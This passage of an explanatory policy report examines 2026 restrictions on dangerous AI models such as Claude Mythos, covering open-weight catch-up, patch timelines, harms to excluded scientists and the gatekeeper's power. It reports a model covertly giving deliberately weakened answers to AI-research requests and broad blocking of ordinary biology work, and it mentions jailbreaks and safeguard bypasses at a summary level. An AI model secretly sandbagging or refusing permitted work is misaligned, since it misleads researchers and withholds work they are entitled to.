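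A user can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. On September 30, OpenAI published an account on its *Security* page of how it disrupted a coordinated campaign of this kind. Copying a whole model takes a very large number of answers, so a customer attempting it should stand out in a restricted program with few users. Copying one narrow skill may take far fewer. An approved security firm asks for exploits every day, so its usage records would look much the same if it were also saving the answers to train another model.

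The last route bypasses approved users. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the restriction also depends on Fable's safeguards. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* notes that guardrails are often simple and that users can sometimes undo them. Fable's classifiers are much stronger than the hidden instructions the article describes, but Amazon's narrow jailbreak in June showed that they can fail too. Anthropic pays outsiders to find such weaknesses.

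Even if Anthropic vetted every Mythos user perfectly, a broad failure of the safeguards on Fable, the public edition, would give the same abilities to anyone with a subscription. Since June, the restriction has been only as secure as those safeguards. An equally capable model from another developer would also make the list of approved users irrelevant.

### What a developer can enforce alone

A developer can, on its own, limit the number of users, set access keys to expire, run classifiers, keep records and switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did in June. It can also protect its weights without new laws, but probably not from the most capable governments unless intelligence agencies warn it about them.

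The developer needs other organizations to help interpret suspicious logs, because only the laboratory knows whether a new experiment belongs to the project and only the employer knows who was using the computer. The developer can limit what contractors have access to and audit them, but it can't watch all their staff. Requiring customers and contractors to report problems helps only if they look for them, and they will look harder if they won't lose access for reporting honestly.

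Bans also work better if developers tell each other whom they have removed. Otherwise, someone Anthropic has removed can apply to OpenAI or Google the next day, and neither will know about the removal. But sharing names would be risky without legal rules, because competitors would be exchanging customer data, and one company's mistake could shut an innocent scientist out of all three programs.

Law enforcement has to do the rest, because a developer can sue a customer who breaks a contract but can't arrest a reseller, search a building or seize an exploit from a computer. After the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts and passed what it knew to government authorities. If the scientists were working at a military institute in a country that approved of the research, even those authorities may have been able to do little.

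## How long a temporary restriction lasts and what it gains

A restriction that nobody breaks still stops working once attackers can get an equally capable model somewhere else. What matters is how much defenders have finished by then, and a simple subtraction gives a rough measure:

useful head start = time until attackers have an equal capability − time defenders need to find, fix and deploy

A temporary restriction keeps a capability from attackers only until they can get it from the earliest available source, which could be an open-weight model, a rival's product, a stolen login, leaked weights or the developer's own public release. A repair counts as deployed only once people have installed it, because a patch that is merely available on a vendor's website protects nobody.

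Suppose attackers get an equal model after 200 days and defenders need 180 days to finish their repairs. The defenders' head start is 20 days. If a rival publishes an equal model on day 60, or a criminal group obtains an approved login that day, the head start becomes 60 − 180 = −120 days, so attackers have the same tool for 120 days while defenders are still making repairs.

The restriction may still have helped in that case, because defenders repair flaws one at a time and whatever they finish before day 60 stays fixed. At a steady pace, they would have fixed a third of the flaws by then. If they had started with the most damaging ones, they might have prevented much more than a third of the harm.

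### How soon attackers catch up

The open-weight route is the easiest to measure because outsiders can test the models directly. But two estimates from late 2026 differ by a factor of about two.

The longer estimate covers only hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160. Among closed models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had scored 162 and 165 in April, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

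In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability instead, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

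The two estimates cover different skills and models. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use, which leaves out restricted models such as Mythos Preview. This understates the lag that matters for a restriction, because the head start begins when vetted users get the model.

The lag also depends on the date of the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, though neither model had changed. The calculation should use the lag on the day of release, because that is when attackers get an open model. Epoch AI's figure measures the lag in October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August, when it was only about four or five months behind.

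The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar result by comparing release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on GLM-5.2, which was released in June and preceded GLM-5.3. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap, which it calls "preparation time" for defenders, appears to be shrinking.

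Open models may be further behind than their scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of 4 to 6 months where the test questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, and Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its tests may slightly underestimate them.

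On June 26, less than three months after Project Glasswing began, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already caught up with Mythos Preview. That was probably premature, because on AISI's short tasks the open model GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's testing center, reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking abilities.

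GLM-5.3, an open model, came much closer to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on a test in which models try to attack the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a Chinese competitor, but Epoch AI's index also places GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview.

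Therefore, four or five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, attackers had roughly the same exploit-writing ability. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to need another 6 to 12 months, but one of them needed about three.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos Preview in April, but OpenAI could filter its users' requests and close their accounts. A rival's hosted model ends defenders' head start only over attackers who can get past its safeguards.

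### How long repairs take

In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw normally gives the developer 90 days to fix it before making it public. If a patch comes sooner, they wait about 45 days after the patch so that users can install it.

Anthropic reported in May that patches took two weeks on average. Adding 45 days for installation gives 59 days from the report of a flaw to protection. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only a small share of the reported flaws by then, and the two-week average presumably leaves out slow repairs that were still unfinished.

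Later figures for open-source software look much worse. The security company VulnCheck tracks the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the flaws it has found in such software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by early November. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed, 15 more than in September.

The total is a poor base for measuring the share of flaws fixed, because many of those findings are unchecked candidates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October 8 because it lacked the people to review more. The ledger listed 7,349 findings, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn reports. About 4% of those 5,276 were fixed.

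That percentage is probably too low as well. At 15 repairs every two months, the rest would take more than 50 years to repair, which suggests that the ledger misses many repairs. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some projects patch flaws without announcing it. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches in its own products never appears there. Some reports also need no repair. By November, Daniel Stenberg of curl had examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

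Large vendors are fixing far more security flaws than before. Microsoft shipped over 5,100 security fixes in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The increase is due to AI tools in general, not just Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), Oracle switched from quarterly to monthly security updates. This cuts the longest scheduled wait for a fix from three months to one.

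Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3's ability to do this with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes in the public code before users receive the update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the model turned such fixes into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 took eight hours and $20.40 to build an exploit from public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome.

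The 45 days that the convention allows for installing a patch are therefore much more dangerous than before. In November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair a flaw in OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, that attackers were already using. The developers of OpenSSH have noticed that when an AI tool finds a flaw, another researcher sometimes finds it independently soon afterwards. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

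However, defenders don't have to repair every flaw in time. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the public CVE catalog in 2026, only about 200 had reached CISA's list of flaws attackers are known to have used. A hospital can't use that list to predict which flaw attackers will choose next, but the small share suggests that a short head start could be valuable if defenders first repair the flaws attackers are likely to use.

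### The head start from Mythos Preview

By the end of the first month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws. If a large software company takes 30 days to search for flaws, 14 to patch them and 45 to get the update installed by customers, the whole process takes roughly 89 days. If GLM-5.3 gave attackers an equal capability after about 130 days, these companies had around 41 days to spare.

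That estimate is optimistic, because no company finds all its flaws in a month and many customers take longer than 45 days to update. It also leaves out the unapproved group on Discord that gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. If those people had been attackers, defenders would have been 89 days behind them.

Volunteer projects did much worse. On October 8, six months after Glasswing began, Anthropic still hadn't manually checked most of its candidate flaws, and GLM-5.3 was already available for download. Repairs to any real flaws among the unchecked candidates hadn't started when the restriction ended.

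A longer restriction would not have solved this, because Anthropic couldn't stop Z.ai from publishing its model. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would have added just as much to the head start by shortening the time defenders needed. Anthropic now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. That speeds up reporting but leaves more of the work to volunteers.

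### Why biology needs longer

OpenAI says a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so a head start as long as those measured in hacking would end before the drug was ready. Vaccines can be developed faster in an emergency. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and US regulators authorized the first vaccine 11 months later, after governments had spent billions of dollars. CEPI, the vaccine coalition that uses GPT-Rosalind, wants to cut this to 100 days.

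But a head start doesn't help vaccine makers in the same way it helps software companies. Microsoft can find and fix a flaw in Windows before an attacker discovers it, because the flaw already exists. Vaccine makers can't target a germ that nobody has designed yet, so their 100 days would begin only once doctors had recognized the outbreak, however long the restriction had lasted.

Defenders can use the time before attackers have an equal model to put in place measures that work against many germs. Stockpiling masks might take months, while refitting the ventilation of a country's schools and hospitals would take many years. If the refitting took five years and attackers had an equal model after one, the work would finish four years after attackers caught up, though each refitted building would still protect the people inside it.

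The lag in hacking may not apply to biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. An open model could take longer to catch up in biology, but it might have weak safeguards when it arrives, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison.

### How long the restrictions lasted

The restrictions on whole models have mostly been short. GPT-2 had the longest, and it was by far the weakest of the models.

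| Model | Restricted from | Wider release | Length | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | 264 days | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, when Fable 5 launched | 63 days | Mythos, the edition with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | Planned for the following weeks | Some weeks, as planned | OpenAI's separate models for security work |
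| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | August 2026 | About two weeks | Nothing |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | October 13, 2026 | 13 days | The version without cyber guardrails |

The 63-day figure for Mythos Preview does not account for the June shutdown, which delayed lasting public access to Fable 5 until July 1, 85 days after Glasswing began.

Every 2026 restriction on a whole model was shorter than the 89 days that a large company might need under the optimistic estimate. The 13 days of restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon were enough to find some flaws and patch a few, but not to install the patches on millions of computers. Google could release the model so soon only because its safeguards were supposed to keep attackers from using the most dangerous abilities.

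Anthropic lifted only part of its restriction on Mythos. The public got a version after 63 days, but in December, eight months after Glasswing began, a penetration tester still needed Anthropic's approval to develop exploits with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai, which gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks of testing and then published the weights. Z.ai's restriction ended completely, as did OpenAI's on GPT-2, but neither developer could then reverse the release.

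Anthropic has a reasonable argument for a permanent program, because the abilities it covers keep changing and each new model can give approved users a new head start. By October, the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. In December, approved users had access to abilities that no open model had yet matched, as Glasswing's partners had in April.

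The same argument suggests that developers should stop restricting older abilities once attackers have them. GLM-5.3 can already write some kinds of exploit, so refusing to let ordinary security workers write the same kinds does little to hinder attackers. A developer can't easily limit Mythos 5.2 to what Mythos Preview could do in April, but it could loosen the restrictions on Mythos Preview once an open-weight model matches it, and keep vetting users of Mythos 5.2.

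### Ways to end a restriction

An expiry date is the simplest rule. Software security already has one. Researchers normally publish a flaw after 90 days even if the vendor hasn't repaired it, which makes vendors work faster. An expiry date for a restricted model would put similar pressure on defenders and stop the developer from extending the restriction for commercial reasons. But the date is hard to choose. A 90-day limit on Mythos Preview would have expired on July 6, when most open-source repairs were unfinished and weeks before GLM-5.3 gave attackers anything comparable.

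A developer can instead keep a model restricted until it passes a test. Anthropic made strong safeguards its condition for a general release, and launched Fable 5 a week after writing that it didn't have them yet. It may have finished the work that week, but it had set no pass mark in its announcement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

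A test of safeguards also doesn't show whether defenders are ready. Before release, the developer could require, for example, that vendors have patched 90% of the most serious confirmed flaws and that users have had 45 days to install the updates. But a few overloaded projects could then delay the release for everyone, including people who might have helped fix the flaws.

Another rule would end the restriction when an equally capable open-weight model appears. AISI, CAISI or Epoch AI could judge this without relying on the developer's word, although the choice of test might move the date by months. A more serious flaw is that defenders outside the program would get these capabilities no earlier than attackers, and would still have all their repairs to do.

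The developer should therefore widen access before rivals catch up, and the head-start formula gives a rough date. If the developer expects an open model to match its own on day 200, and ordinary companies need 90 days to find flaws, fix them and deploy the fixes, it should give those companies access by day 110. Anthropic widened access in stages but overestimated how long rivals would take to catch up, so a developer should leave a margin for error.

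The last option is a restriction that lapses unless the gatekeeper justifies renewing it. For example, the gatekeeper might have to show every three months that attackers still lacked an equally capable model and that defenders were making good use of the time. Anthropic could easily have justified keeping Mythos Preview restricted in July, when no open model matched it and the backlog of repairs was long. By October it would have struggled to justify this, though it could have made a separate case for restricting its newer models.

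Renewal suits biology better than an expiry date, because nobody knows how many years the defenses will take. At each renewal, a gatekeeper could report how many buildings have cleaner air or how many masks are in storage, and explain what another year would add. Renewal also forces the gatekeeper to reassess the state of repairs and rivals' models, which caught up faster in 2026 than Anthropic had predicted. But if a company can approve its own renewals, it can extend a restriction indefinitely.

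## What exclusion costs scientists

The longer a restriction lasts, the more it harms the people it excludes, most of whom are honest. In 2026 the harm was most obvious for biologists, who could pay for Anthropic's strongest public model and still not use it for their work. The restrictions also made results harder to check, and people who study AI needed things that no vetting program gave them.

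### Biology on the public model

Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5 in June, as it explained two months later. The low overall rate of interruptions at launch was an average across all users, including people writing software, but a virologist would have run into the filter constantly. At the same time, Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

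Anthropic's reason was that its tests had shown Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon "significant uplift", meaning help they couldn't find anywhere else. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Releasing it with the existing filter gave physicists and programmers the model sooner but restricted biologists' use of it.

The 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August mostly helped students, doctors and patients reading their lab results. The subjects that stayed blocked, such as virology and molecular design, are the ones professionals work on, so a laboratory that designs new molecules may have noticed almost no change. In September Anthropic's help center still described Fable as "not recommended for professional biology research", according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that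 advises life science companies on AI.

The improvement also varied by product. IntuitionLabs reports that fallbacks of all kinds fell by about 67% in the Claude.ai chat service, but by 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the platform where developers connect their own programs to the model. Laboratories that run large analyses are more likely to use the last two. But these figures include blocked cybersecurity requests, so they don't show how much biologists in particular gained.

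Some of the blocks were hard to predict. The filters also scan connected files, search results and the model's memory, so a scientist could trigger one by asking for a simple chart with a folder of virology papers connected. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task. Others stopped trying, and Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, quotes someone who builds language models for genomes and "won't even try to talk to Fable". People who give up send no requests for the filter to block, so a drop in the number of fallbacks can hide some of the loss.

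How much scientists lose when their questions are rerouted to a weaker model depends on the task. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%. Fable reroutes biology questions to Opus 5, which is older than Opus 5.5. The gap is much smaller in designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, although it tested Opus without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

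Anthropic's own scientists had access to the restricted model, Mythos Preview. They used it and Opus 4.8 to design proteins against 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. For four or more targets, the designs bound at least as tightly as the best previously reported. The results suggest what a medical laboratory could do with Mythos Preview, though part of the work used Opus 4.8, which was on general sale.

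### The sudden loss of Fable 5

The US directive of June 12 then took Fable away from scientists in every other field. Those in the US and abroad lost access at the same time, for 19 days.

The shutdown probably destroyed little work, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few laboratories could have built much on it. The much longer closure of UK Biobank's platform did far more damage. But nobody knew in June that the shutdown would last only 19 days, and a group planning a year of experiments needs to know that its tools will remain available. Foreign laboratories had more reason to worry, because officials let American organizations have Mythos back first.

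Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Science, a workbench for fields such as genomics and structural biology, at the end of June, while it was still preparing to bring Fable back. Anthropic was inviting scientists to move more of their work onto a service whose best model had just become unavailable without notice. A careful laboratory would keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one on its own computers, and would then have to test each analysis on both. That is easier for a large institute than for a group of three.

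### Results that others can't repeat

Scientists trust a result more when other people can repeat it. Suppose a laboratory reports that it used Mythos to identify three promising drug targets from 10,000 patient records. A skeptic would want to give the model the same records and see whether it identifies the same three, but can't do so without approval to use Mythos.

Even an approved skeptic may not get the same model, because developers replace models every few months and adjust the filters in between. After the August update, Fable itself might have answered a question that it had passed to a weaker model in July. Once a developer retires or withdraws a model, nobody outside can repeat the work.

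Results from hosted models were hard to reproduce even before anyone restricted access. Researchers used to be able to lower a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance goes into its choice of words, but Anthropic no longer lets users change it on its recent models. A 2026 preprint cited by IntuitionLabs, whose authors include data editors at economics journals, concludes that exact reproduction is generally impossible with commercial hosted models. Another preprint reports 480 data analyses on six models, in which some estimates led to different conclusions even at a temperature of zero. So even a laboratory with full access can't always repeat its own result, and restricting access makes reproduction harder.

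Rerouting creates a less obvious error. A team might ask Fable to score 1,000 grant proposals for originality, and 60 proposals about dangerous viruses might trigger the filter and go to Opus instead. If virology then scores lower than other fields, the reason may be that Opus scores differently from Fable, not that the virology proposals are less original. Scoring more proposals wouldn't remove the error, because the filter would keep sending the same subject to Opus.

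Anthropic labels answers from the substitute model, so a careful team can notice the switch. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every switch, and to repeat important analyses. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request stops the work instead of going to the substitute model.

Scientists can check many discoveries without repeating what the model did. Anyone with the right equipment can make a protein that Mythos designed and measure how well it binds, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, did this with Anthropic's designs. A computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Checking a result without access to the model is hardest when the model's judgment is the evidence, as with the patient records, or when the scientist is studying the model.

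Journals could reduce the problem by asking for complete prompts and answers, which would let readers look for mistakes even if they can't run the model. A gatekeeper could also admit a reviewer for a few weeks to repeat one analysis. That would work only if the developer kept the old version running.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help to people who study AI, and at first users were not told when the limit applied. The model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this was disclosed in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

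Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. That share was small because most customers never train a model, but the limits could have affected much of the traffic from a researcher who trains models for a living. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. After a day of protest, it made the limits visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

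The limit was much worse for science because it was hidden. A researcher who is openly refused can turn to another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may decide that a good idea doesn't work, or publish a false measurement of the model's abilities. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that the policy would also weaken help for people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

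In June, *Open platforms beat power plays*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that visible limits still left these researchers without the model's full help. Lambert thought Anthropic should have set up a program to give academics and nonprofit researchers the model without these safeguards, while accepting that the company might need to check who its customers were. Such a program would treat AI research much as Anthropic now treats biology and security.

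### What outside testers need

Vetted biologists mostly want the model to answer their questions, but many AI researchers also want to examine how it produces the answers. They may need access to its activations (the numbers it computes internally) or permission to retrain it and see how its behavior changes, and approval for Mythos provides neither.

Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* describes a plan that runs through 2027 and gives each selected researcher roughly the access of a $200-a-month subscription. The plan doesn't include the weights or training data, which AI researchers have long requested. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that keeping the weights helps to prevent misuse. That is a strong argument, but withholding them leaves outsiders relying on the companies' own accounts of what is inside the models.

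Part of the disagreement disappears if researchers can get more than answers but less than a copy of the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three levels for outsiders who test whether a model is dangerous:

| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
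|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Very little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible word | A substantial amount about the model and its safeguards | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internal data and retrain the model | Comprehensive information, including about training | A major advance, or a release that depends on the tests |

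These levels of access matter because a test can miss a dangerous ability. A model that fails to design a toxin may lack the skill or may be refusing to use it. Testing a version without refusals helps to distinguish the two, as does reading the model's written reasoning. Access to the internals lets testers search more thoroughly for abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. More access can also make testers less likely to exaggerate a model's abilities, because they can rerun and adjust their tests.

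Testers also need enough time with a model. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe testing periods of more than 20 working days, which would let testers design methods for that model and fix those that fail. They also want testers to keep access to a version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests.

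Deeper access also carries risks. Researchers have already worked out details of a hosted model's hidden structure from the word probabilities it returns. Someone who can retrain a model and study its filters will learn how to get past them, and a dishonest tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with accounts that expire, supervised rooms and systems that let testers examine a model without copying it. Some of those systems are still slow and awkward. For example, secure enclaves let a tester work on a model without seeing its secrets, but they require everyone to be online at once.

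Open-weight models give academics a partial substitute. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, inspect its internals and keep an unchanged copy for others to use. But a safety researcher who finds a weakness in it can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 has the same one.

### Countries and institutions left out

Scientists outside rich countries may have a harder time getting through vetting. Steph Batalis had raised a worry about scientists abroad, and in April the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation took it up. Its *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) questioned who gets to define legitimacy and how researchers outside Western institutions would get fair access. Neither Batalis nor the foundation gave a count of scientists refused, so this was a warning about how the programs would work rather than a finding about how they had worked.

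OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to American customers from April until September, so a hospital in Toronto had to wait about five months, no matter how well it could prove its good intentions. Honest scientists in regions Anthropic doesn't serve can't apply, and those who connect through a server elsewhere look like the people Anthropic bans.

There is little public data on who got access. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, but as many as 135 of them could be in one country. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presents 20 partners from around the world for its free credits. OpenAI named the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris among the first to benefit from its academic program, and both can easily prove that they are real institutions. Outsiders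 would need the number of applicants and approvals for each country to detect unfairness. UK Biobank has reported that about a fifth of its successful applications came from China, so a gatekeeper can publish at least part of this data.

Access also depends on rank within a university. Only the head of a laboratory could register for the 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that Anthropic offered scientists in August, so a doctoral student gets one only if the professor adds them. Any researcher can apply for Anthropic's free credits, but the company checks each application for biological risk and can disqualify applicants at its sole discretion.

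### Scientists whose experiments looked dangerous

A few researchers lost access because of what they were studying. Some biologists thought Anthropic had overstated the five cases in its September report on misuse. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Scientists often put mutations already seen in nature into a harmless stand-in for a virus to learn what the mutations do. In one of the five cases, the aim was to find mutations that made a poxvirus less harmful to mice.

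Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against risky experiments on viruses, had little sympathy for the users in the five cases, pointing out in *Anthropic Park 2* that all of them had hidden who they were or tried to get around the safeguards, which conscientious researchers don't normally do. That is a fair reason to close an account, but it is weaker evidence of a weapons project, because a scientist in a region that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide their location to use Claude at all, even to correct their English.

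The bans may not have hindered these scientists much. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that nothing in Anthropic's examples would have been impossible without AI. If he is right, the researchers could continue their work more slowly. Anthropic also moved some suspicious accounts to older models, a milder penalty than a ban, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names to avoid harming legitimate research.

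### Compared with refusal for everyone

How serious these losses are depends on what access scientists would otherwise have had. Before the vetting programs, developers often restricted dangerous subjects for everybody. Many chatbots wouldn't explain which mutations make the COVID-19 virus spread more easily, for example, even to someone working on a vaccine. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Researchers who pass vetting gain access to a less restricted model than they would otherwise have had.

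James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, called those blanket refusals "frustrating" but "the right thing to do" in a TIME article that Jaano Junction republished. His company makes synthetic DNA for laboratories, so he knows what researchers want and what a malicious customer might order. If he is right, it is hard to object to a policy that refuses fewer people.

Biologists who did not get access could still use Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's leading public model until June. Fable routed their questions there, so apart from the interruptions, they could do what they had done the week before. They missed an improvement that other people received. That is a real loss if the improvement would have led to a treatment, but a smaller one than losing a tool they already relied on.

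The benefits of excluding scientists are much harder to measure than the losses. Batalis noted that biological attacks offer far fewer cases to learn from than cyberattacks, which happen all the time. A developer can count the vaccine questions it blocked but can't know how many epidemics it prevented. The filters do stop most openly dangerous requests, and they refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in a SecureBio test that IntuitionLabs cites. The test doesn't show how many of those prompts would have led to harm if answered.

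Vetted access is also no improvement on blanket refusal for scientists who can't apply. A virologist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve had no access when the company refused everyone and still has none, while competing laboratories abroad can now get it.

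## The gatekeeper's power and how to check it

When some laboratories get a model that their competitors can't use, whoever decides who gets access has power over all of them, even if its decisions are completely fair. The gatekeeper can make one company's product better than another's, and people who depend on its approval have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### How access becomes an advantage

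Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. By June 2026 they were also competing on which models they could use, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic had chosen two security vendors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as launch partners for Project Glasswing. A smaller rival without access had to compete with them using a weaker model. Axios left open whether approved firms would build products the others couldn't match.

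Organizations spent the two months after the launch lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some of the lobbying was probably useful, because a company that runs water systems can explain better than most what an attack on them would do. But lobbying favors organizations that already know someone at Anthropic and can pay staff to keep asking. Anthropic has since opened a public application portal, which gives organizations without contacts a way to apply.

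Anthropic also competes with some of the firms it vets, because it sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, which can run on Mythos. A security firm needs Anthropic's approval for each product it wants to sell that is built on the restricted models, and Anthropic can remove the firm from the program if it serves customers without approval. The firm can apply to offer a tightly limited product for defenders, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests. These rules have good safety reasons, but they also mean that a competitor has to describe each new product to Anthropic before launching it.

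A firm that has built its business on a restricted model may hesitate to criticize the supplier. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access when it sees violations of its policies. OpenAI's biology terms are broader and allow any action the company deems necessary to protect its services "or its business". A university laboratory that published an embarrassing study of the model would have no clear protection under that wording. OpenAI may never use the clause this way, but it could still make a cautious scientist keep quiet.

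Competition protects applicants by limiting the gatekeeper's power. In May, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were offering their own models to organizations that lacked access to Mythos, such as European banks, according to Tech Brew. Countries can also turn to other suppliers, and the Stimson Center warns that some may choose Chinese AI if they fear that Washington could cut off American models. But competition also shortens defenders' head start, because each new supplier of a dangerous ability gives attackers another place to try to get it.

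### The Glasswing confidentiality terms

Anthropic's first terms for Glasswing gave it control over information as well as access. From the program's launch on April 7, a nondisclosure agreement barred partners from sharing their findings outside it, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. A bank that found a flaw in software used across the industry couldn't simply warn other banks.

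Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored one of the bills on reviewing new models, wrote to Anthropic asking it to drop this part of the agreement (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to tell smaller organizations with similar software what the model had found. Many of those would never get access or couldn't afford to use it. He accepted that someone should vet who receives such warnings, and he urged OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its own cyber program.

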